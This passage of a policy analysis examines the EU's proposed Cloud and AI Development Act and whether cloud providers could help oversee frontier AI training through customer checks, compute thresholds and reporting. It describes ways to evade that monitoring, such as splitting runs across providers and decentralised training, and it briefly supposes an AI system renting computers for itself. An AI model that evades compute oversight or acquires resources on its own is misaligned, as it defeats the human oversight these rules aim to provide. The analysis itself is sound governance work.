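Solier, a Spanish conservative, and Van Lanschot, a Dutch Green, warned when they presented their joint draft that the Commission's version could lead to "label shopping" and "sovereignty washing", according to Matheson. They want each level to mean the same thing in every country.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Rapporteurs' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the level | Each government, though the Commission can change it | A common list, from which governments must justify any departure |
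| Tax and social security records, critical health information | Depends on the government's assessment | Level 3 |
| Classified information, defence and intelligence | Depends on the government's assessment | Level 4 |
| Private companies in critical sectors | Voluntary assessments, unless the Commission makes them compulsory | Compulsory assessments of critical activities |
| Time to move to a suitable service | 12 months | 6 months |
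| Auditors | No accreditation | Accreditation |

The common list would settle many of the cases that the Commission left to governments. The city tax office would probably need level 3 for its records, so it could no longer keep them with AWS unless the Commission approved the United States. A single list would also address CCIA's complaint about 27 interpretations, though not in the way CCIA wanted. The list could weaken the EU's defence under trade law, because governments would no longer examine each activity before excluding foreign bidders.

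The six-month deadline is hard to justify. The Dutch government has allowed itself several years to move to its own cloud, and techUK reasonably warns that there would not be enough European services to meet demand. A short deadline would also push buyers towards using the exceptions.

The draft would extend the system to private companies such as banks and energy suppliers, but only for activities that matter to essential services, public security or public order. A bank might need level 3 for its payment system and still run its marketing website on AWS, if it kept the two apart. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that the telecom operators welcome the draft overall but have doubts about this extension. They sell cloud services but also run critical networks, so they might have to meet the requirements as customers.

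Some of the amendments would help foreign companies. At the higher levels, staff could be EU residents instead of citizens, and the rules on where providers keep telemetry would be looser. The rapporteurs also want the Commission to use delegated acts under Article 18, which covers the approval of foreign countries. techUK counts this as an easing of the rules, but it could just as easily make approval harder, because either the Parliament or the Council could then block an approval.

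### Where governments stand

Ministers in the Council agree on the aim but not on the rules. The Council of the EU (2025) said digital sovereignty should be "bold, yet risk-based and open", wording both sides can accept. Infostart reports that after the ministers' meeting of 1 December 2026, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen likewise promised to strengthen Europe's ability to act while keeping the single market open.

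According to techUK, the main change in the Council's draft is to remove defence and national security from the Act. Governments see these as their own responsibility. The change would exclude many of the most likely users of level 4 and put the Council in direct conflict with the rapporteurs, who list both subjects at that level.

France led the campaign for ownership rules in the EU's cloud certificate and has an interest in making levels 3 and 4 at least as strict as SecNumCloud. Germany has moved closer to the French view of dependence, and the two governments held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025 and set up a joint task force. But German industry wants to keep some foreign suppliers. Bitkom's *Cloud AI Development Act* welcomes the four levels and asks for openness to "trusted partners".

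The Netherlands opposed the ownership rules in the certificate, but it now rates cloud services by the Commission's SEAL grades and is building a cloud without American operators. Its concern about dependence has clearly grown, though it may still not want strict rules for other buyers.

Smaller countries also care about where the investment goes. Slovakia wants to preserve competition and give smaller states fair access to computing capacity, according to TASR. It has agreed to coordinate with Poland, Czechia and Hungary, but the four countries together have too few people to block the Act. Greece supports sovereignty "without isolationism" and a balanced spread of data centres across the EU, according to myportal.gr's *Δ. Παπαστεργίου*.

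According to Matheson, the Parliament's committees have provisionally scheduled their vote for mid-March 2027, and the full Parliament would vote in April. The Council must also agree on its position before the two can settle on a final text, so adoption in late 2027 would require quick negotiations. Techzine estimates that the Act would be ready in November 2027 if it took as long as the European Chips Act (17 months), in June 2028 if it took as long as NIS2, and in 2029 or 2030 if it took as long as the GDPR or the AI Act.

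## Could these rules be used to oversee AI development?

These rules could not be used to oversee AI development in their present form. SecNumCloud, EUCS and the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act set conditions for cloud providers, but none of them would require a provider to tell an authority that a customer was training a powerful AI model. Providers already hold much of the information an authority would want, because they charge by the chip and the hour, but only a new law could make them report it routinely. The EU has stronger powers under the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, which it can use against companies that offer models in Europe, wherever they train those models.

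### Five things oversight would need

Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Many developers rent those chips from cloud providers, which makes the provider a possible control point, where an authority can obtain information about AI work or restrict it. Governments already use banks this way against money laundering, by requiring them to check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious payments.

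Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed applying banks' know-your-customer rules to companies that rent out computing power for AI. They were advising the American government, whose export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips but not from renting them over a network. They also worried that future models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Renting has an advantage for regulators because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

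Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, worked out what providers could do in practice. Together the two papers give five functions:

- Identify the customer. Providers already collect names, payment details and internet addresses, but customers can fake much of this. For the few that rent enough chips to train a frontier model, a provider could investigate who ultimately owns the company. Egan and Heim add that identity checks could stop an AI system from renting computers for itself.
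- Detect very large computing jobs. The provider estimates how much computing a customer has used and whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one.
- Keep and report records. The provider stores this information and sends some of it to an authority, for example when a customer passes a threshold.
- Let an authority verify. The authority compares what the developer has declared with what the provider recorded.
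- Restrict service. The provider closes an account, reduces the computing available or refuses to supply chips until the customer has notified the authority.

Heim and colleagues also give providers the job of protecting models from theft. The European schemes already help with this, since SecNumCloud and EUCS mainly test security. The usual defences stop opportunistic attackers but probably not state-backed hackers, so the researchers suggest stricter security standards for any provider that can host frontier training.

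The United States began to put part of the idea into practice. An executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. The department proposed rules in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order a year later, before the rules were final.

### What the European instruments require

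The table compares the five functions with the French qualification, the first EUCS draft (2020) and the proposed Act. Later EUCS drafts changed the ownership conditions, which do not affect these functions.

| Function | SecNumCloud 3.2 | EUCS, first draft | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Controls on user accounts and access (chapter 9), but no check on who owns the customer | Similar controls on accounts and access (IAM group) | No duty |
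| Detect very large jobs | Monitoring for security problems (chapter 12) | Monitoring of capacity and security (OPS group) | No duty on providers; the Commission tracks total capacity (Article 15) |
| Keep and report records | Event logs (chapter 12) and reports of security incidents (chapter 16) | Event logs (OPS group) and rules for answering government requests (INQ group) | Usage logs for auditors (Annex III) and reports of changes that affect the provider's recognition (Article 23) |
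| Let an authority verify | Assessors and ANSSI check the provider | Certification bodies check the provider | Auditors and national authorities check the provider (Articles 20 and 26) |
| Restrict service | ANSSI can withdraw the qualification | The issuing body can withdraw the certificate | The authority can revoke recognition and order the provider to end an infringement (Articles 17 and 26) |

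Almost all of these rules concern the provider's own conduct. An authority could check whether a provider keeps its servers in the EU, but it would have no reason to ask what customers do with them. The most relevant rules are the INQ controls in the first EUCS draft, which require a legal assessment before a provider hands data to a government agency. These controls govern how the provider responds to a request and do not give any agency a new right to request data.

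The Act's annexes have even less to do with AI oversight than the table suggests. In Annex III, the European Commission defines a customer as a public sector body, so a private AI developer renting chips from a recognised provider isn't a customer for the purposes of the audit. The auditors may look at records of who used the service, when, and which functions they used, but they would do so to check that a ministry's data had stayed in Europe.

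National authorities would have wide powers to inspect providers, but only over suspected infringements of the Act, and training a model doesn't infringe it. If an inspector looking into a provider's ownership found invoices for an enormous training run, the Act wouldn't require her to inform anyone responsible for AI. In recital 59, the European Commission asks the authorities to cooperate with other national bodies, and mentions those for data protection and cybersecurity but not those that supervise AI.

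Other laws already cover parts of the five functions. A prosecutor can order a provider to produce records about a customer suspected of a crime. EU sanctions forbid companies from serving certain customers, and since October 2025 they have also restricted AI and high-performance computing services for Russia, so providers need some idea of who rents their chips. These powers depend on the customer's identity or on a suspected crime, not on the size of a computing job. Routine reports on very large jobs would need new legislation.

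### A training run of 10^25 operations

Such a reporting duty could use a threshold from the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers) to train it. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety or society.

Suppose a start-up in Munich wants to train a model of exactly this size on chips from a European provider whose service holds level 3. Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. This rate is realistic, since Meta's published figures for the largest Llama 3.1 model imply about 3.4 × 10^14.

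10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

6.9 million chip-hours ÷ 10,000 chips ≈ 694 hours ≈ 29 days

At an illustrative price of €2 per chip-hour, the start-up would pay about €14 million, an order any provider would notice. Heim and colleagues describe what providers can usually observe, and their categories apply to this run as follows.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it would show |
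|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Yes | The start-up's name, address and bank account |
| Billing records | Yes | 10,000 connected chips for 29 days |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Steady, heavy use with regular exchanges between the chips, which suggests training |
| How busy each chip is | Some providers collect it | A closer estimate of the operations performed |
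| Code, training data and settings | No | What kind of model it is and what it learns from |

An authority could calculate the maximum number of operations from the invoice alone. At the H100's full speed of about 10^15 operations a second, 6.9 million chip-hours could yield 2.5 × 10^25 operations, two and a half times what the start-up actually used. An authority that wanted to find every customer reaching 10^25 operations could assume full speed and ask for a report after 2.8 million chip-hours, which the start-up would reach on the twelfth day. It would then also receive reports about many customers that had stayed well below 10^25.

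None of the three cloud instruments would require the provider to report any of this. SecNumCloud and EUCS would require it to deal with a security breach during the run, and the Act would require it to report changes to itself that affected its recognition. Under EU energy rules, the data centre's operator would include the run's electricity in its yearly figures, because the reporting duty starts at 500 kilowatts and the chips alone can draw about 7 megawatts. Those figures wouldn't identify the start-up.

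The start-up must itself notify the Commission under Article 52 of the AI Act, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of knowing that it will. Booking 10,000 chips takes planning, so the start-up would probably know early enough that the notice would be due before the training ended.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let developers estimate their total computation by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. The cloud provider's invoices contain the first two numbers, and the chip's specifications give the third. An authority with access to the invoices could therefore check most of the start-up's calculation, or discover a developer that had sent no notice. No European rule gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, routine access to these invoices.

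### How reliable is the detection?

Billing records are hard for a customer to falsify, so they are good evidence of how much computing the customer used. It is harder to tell what the customer used it for, because a company that answers millions of chatbot requests may use as many chips as one that trains a model.

Researchers have trained software to recognise types of computing job from technical measurements. Heim and colleagues describe one experiment in which the software distinguished between AI jobs built on ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using a collection of more than 3,000 jobs. Other researchers got similar results for other kinds of high-performance computing, in some cases by measuring only power use. But most of these researchers ran the jobs themselves on a few types of machine, and real customers' jobs vary much more. An error rate of 5% could also be too high. If the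 software wrongly flagged 5% of customers that weren't training models, a provider with 200 large customers of this kind would wrongly report ten of them.

Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that the provider also ask each large customer what it intends to do, compare the answer with the measured pattern of use, and investigate if the two don't match. This is a sensible design, and it would be cheap if the threshold were high enough to exclude nearly all customers. Its weakness is that a customer that lies carefully might not be caught.

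Such a customer could divide the work among providers. If the start-up used 2.3 million chip-hours at each of three providers, none would reach even the cautious limit of 2.8 million. Money launderers similarly split payments to stay below a bank's reporting limit. An authority could catch the simplest version by collecting reports from all providers at a lower threshold and adding up each customer's use, provided the customer used its real name.

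Splitting a training run used to make it much less efficient, because the chips must constantly exchange results over very fast connections, but that loss has been shrinking. Janet Egan, who co-wrote the original proposal, warned with Jakub Kryś and Yashvardhan Sharma in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that new methods needing less communication could make large runs harder to detect and shut down. These methods were still far from that scale in late 2024, when the company Prime Intellect used one to train a model on machines in several countries. By the usual rule of thumb, that run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/170 of the AI Act's threshold.

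Developers increasingly improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers. The model produces huge numbers of answers during this stage, so to a cloud provider this training can look much like ordinary use by the public. Detection methods designed around the steady pattern of earlier training runs would need revision. A simple count of chip-hours would still work, which is a reason to prefer it as the first test.

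### Can a provider watch what it isn't allowed to read?

Overseeing AI development through cloud providers depends on the providers knowing something about their customers' work. Sovereignty rules and encryption keep customers' data away from providers and outsiders, so a cloud with stricter rules could be less useful for oversight.

The conflict does arise when the provider needs to check the content of the work. If the start-up used confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in the machine's memory, the provider couldn't tell whether the model was a general chatbot or a tool for reading medical scans. It couldn't check whether the training data included dangerous biological research, or whether the start-up had tested the model's safety. Heim and colleagues accept that providers can't verify such details today without looking at the customer's code and data.

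They answer that a first warning doesn't require the content. Encryption doesn't change the number of chips on the invoice, the length of the contract or the electricity the machines consume. An authority could use these to learn that somebody had run a very large job, then question the developer. The answer is convincing for scale, which is what the AI Act's threshold measures.

Some precision would still be lost, because in confidential mode Nvidia's H100 switches off the counters that show how hard the chip is working. The provider might then have to use the maximum figure from the invoice. Detailed usage measurements can also reveal something about a customer's data, which is a reason to report only totals and leave the details with the provider.

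Confidential computing might eventually help with oversight. Customers can use a chip's signed report to check which software it has loaded, and an authority could do the same. A developer could then prove, without handing over the model, that it had run a particular safety test. This method would need further research and would have to withstand physical attacks like those of 2025. The proof would be weakest when the developer owned the data centre and had a reason to cheat, and more believable when a separate cloud provider with no stake in the result ran it.

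The Act's annexes would also need adjusting if the reports covered public bodies. As evidence for levels 2 to 4, the European Commission tells auditors to look for contracts that let the provider use data only to deliver the service, and for proof that the data goes only to subcontractors and recipients the public body has authorised. Customer data includes records of use, so a provider that sent a ministry's chip-hours to the AI Office would appear to break both conditions. Annex III is only indicative, and a legal duty to report would normally override a contract, but the legislature would do better to write an explicit exception than to leave each auditor to resolve the conflict.

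### When the authority is foreign

If the American rules proposed in 2024 had come into force and the Munich start-up had trained its model with AWS in Frankfurt, AWS would have had to tell the US government who the start-up was and that it was training a very capable model. An American official worried about dangerous models would have seen this as ordinary supervision, while a European government would have seen it as a foreign state collecting commercial intelligence on one of Europe's few AI developers.

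Level 1, the lowest, requires public customers' data, including telemetry, to stay in the EU unless the customer explicitly requires otherwise. A provider that sent records of its public customers' AI use to the American government would therefore fail every level. From level 2 upwards, a foreign-controlled provider must also prevent foreign states from obtaining the data. These conditions wouldn't strictly protect the start-up, because it is a private company. But a provider that built its service to keep American authorities out would probably do so for all its customers. At level 1, which doesn't require such a barrier, an American provider could probably still report its private customers to its own government.

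Heim and colleagues write that oversight has to be international because developers could otherwise move to countries with laxer rules. They also accept that American reporting duties could make American providers less attractive to foreign governments. Egan and Heim expected the United States to lead and other countries to align with it, but European governments are now trying to reduce that kind of dependence on American decisions.

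The sovereignty rules do not prevent a provider from reporting to a European authority. That authority could then share limited facts with foreign governments under an agreement, for instance that a run above the threshold took place and that the developer carried out the required tests. The arrangement would resemble a mutual legal assistance treaty. It would be slower than a direct report and would work only between governments that trusted each other's records.

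The Act is meant to prevent foreign governments from interrupting a service, but it leaves European governments free to order a provider to stop a training run if another law gives them the power. A provider is technically able to close any customer's account, even if the customer's files are well encrypted. Blocking one model without interrupting the customer's other work is much harder, because the provider can't see which model is running.

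### Adding a reporting duty by delegated act

Once the Act is adopted, the Commission could try to use it to oversee AI development. Article 16(2) lets the Commission amend the criteria for the four levels by delegated act, without a new law. It might add a criterion that providers must tell the AI Office about any customer that uses more than 2.8 million chip-hours in a three-month period.

Such a criterion would be vulnerable in court. A delegated act must leave the essential elements of the law unchanged and stay within the aims for which the legislature granted the power. The levels exist to protect public buyers from foreign access and disruption, and in recital 85 the European Commission describes its power as one to "update" the criteria. Surveillance of private AI developers would serve a different aim, affect people who have nothing to do with public procurement, and interfere with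 business secrets. Parliaments normally decide on such measures themselves instead of delegating the decision.

The Commission could argue that powerful AI models are themselves a threat to public order. That might persuade a court to accept some conditions on AI services that public bodies buy. It would hardly justify requiring the provider of those services to report on all its other customers.

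It would be safer for the Commission to set a narrower criterion, requiring a recognised service to measure the AI computing that each public customer uses and to keep the records in the EU for a fixed period. Public bodies could use the records to check their bills and see how dependent they had become on one supplier. The records would already exist if a later law gave an authority access to them.

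Politics would add another obstacle. Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from every member state. The Parliament or the Council can then extend the two months they have to object by another three, and either can withdraw the power altogether. (The article that grants the power carries the number 44 in the proposal, while the articles that rely on it refer to Article 45, an error the legislature will presumably correct.)

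Providers could easily avoid even a valid reporting criterion. Recognition covers one service at a time, and only public bodies have to buy recognised services. A provider could keep its office software and storage at level 3 and sell AI training as a separate service without recognition, and it would not have to report anything.

### Conditions on public supercomputers

The EU has more freedom where it supplies the computers itself. Under Articles 8 and 9, it would match the computing time that member states give to frontier AI priority projects. A project with 20 million GPU-hours, as in the earlier example of France, Germany and Spain, could perform about 2.9 × 10^25 operations at the speed assumed here, nearly three times the AI Act's threshold.

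The Commission chooses the projects through open calls and could set conditions in them. It might require a project to register each large training run, give the AI Office access to the finished model for testing, and accept that the operator may suspend its computing time if it breaks the terms. The operator of a public supercomputer assigns machines to each job, so it would know how much computing each project had used. All five functions would be available, and the project would have agreed to them in advance.

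Adding safety conditions to EuroHPC's access policy probably needs no new legislation, although the conditions would have to fit EuroHPC's rules. In recital 35, the European Commission already expects EuroHPC to adapt that policy to the priority projects, so the safety conditions could go into the same revision.

The rules would reach few developers, since only projects backed by at least three governments could apply. A team that wanted to hide dangerous work would also be unlikely to ask the Commission for chips, and strict conditions could drive good teams to private providers. Still, public projects would be useful for testing ways to measure and verify AI computing before anyone imposed them on companies. The Commission wants to explore "secure and verifiable compute approaches" for using AI in sensitive settings (recital 19), and the priority projects could test them.

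### The AI Office's powers over developers

The AI Act instead regulates the company that develops a model and offers it in Europe. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

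Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from the developer, including the amount of computing it used. If that isn't enough, or if independent experts warn of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself and request access to it, including its source code. Article 93 then lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

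Authorities can use these powers to learn much of what a cloud provider could not tell them, such as how a model behaves and how carefully its developer tested it. The powers also apply to foreign companies. An American developer that trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in Spain has to comply, even if no European cloud provider was involved in the training.

However, the AI Office mostly depends on developers to come forward. It can designate a model on its own initiative if it learns that the model meets the conditions, but it must first know that the model exists. Article 91 is addressed to the model's developer, so the Office can't use it to obtain invoices from an independent cloud provider. The gap is smaller for Google, which trains its own models on its own machines, because the company that must answer the Office's questions also holds the records.

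Timing is another problem, because the AI Act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, although the duty to notify can arise earlier. A company that trained a very capable model and used it only for its own research might argue that most of the law didn't apply. AI systems used exclusively for defence or national security are also exempt. Article 93 covers models and their availability but gives no express power to make a provider cut off the chips during training.

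Cloud reports would therefore be most useful at the start, when they could alert the AI Office to a very large training run that nobody had told it about. The Office could then use its existing powers to find out the rest. A reporting duty would fit better in an amendment to the AI Act than in the sovereignty criteria of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, because an amendment could cover every provider above a certain size and send the reports to people who know how to use them.

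### How much frontier training takes place within reach?

Very little of the world's frontier training would fall under the cloud rules, whatever conditions Europe attached to them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the paper's database of AI supercomputers and China 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. The database covered only part of the world's machines, but the gap between those two countries and the rest is too wide for the missing machines to change the conclusion.

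Much of the training inside the EU would also fall outside these rules. A developer that runs its own data centre doesn't buy a cloud service, so neither recognition nor certification applies to it. Mistral has been building its own computing capacity and could increasingly fall into this group. Heim and colleagues saw this problem and wanted companies that train models on their own machines to follow the same rules as companies that rent them.

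A private developer that rents computing capacity has no duty to choose a recognised service, and little reason to pay more for one unless its customers ask. The developers most likely to use recognised services are those working for public bodies. A ministry might adapt an existing model to its own documents on a level 3 cloud, but that usually takes a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations. A defence ministry could train a much larger model at level 4, but the secrecy of the work and the AI Act's exemption would both prevent the AI Office from overseeing it.

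| Where the training takes place | Would the Act's assurance levels apply? | Would the AI Act apply to a model above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| American developer, data centre in the United States | No | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU |
| European developer, its own data centre | No | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU |
| European developer, chips from an unrecognised provider | No | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU |
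| European developer, chips from a recognised provider | To the provider, with no duty to report the training | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU |
| Priority project on a public supercomputer | Probably not, but the call could set conditions | Yes, if the project offers the model in the EU |
| Defence ministry, level 4 cloud | To the provider, with no duty to report the training | Generally not, if the system is exclusively for defence |

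A duty on every operator of a large AI data centre in the EU, whether it rented out the chips or used them itself, would let an authority see the second, third and fourth cases. It would have to cover American-owned sites too, since the hyperscalers are likely to build much of the new capacity. If Europe imposed the duty alone, a developer could avoid it by training in another country. The extra distance would make little difference, because training, unlike running a chatbot, doesn't have to happen close to users. The AI Office would then again depend on the developer to notify it, or on what the American or Chinese government chose to share.
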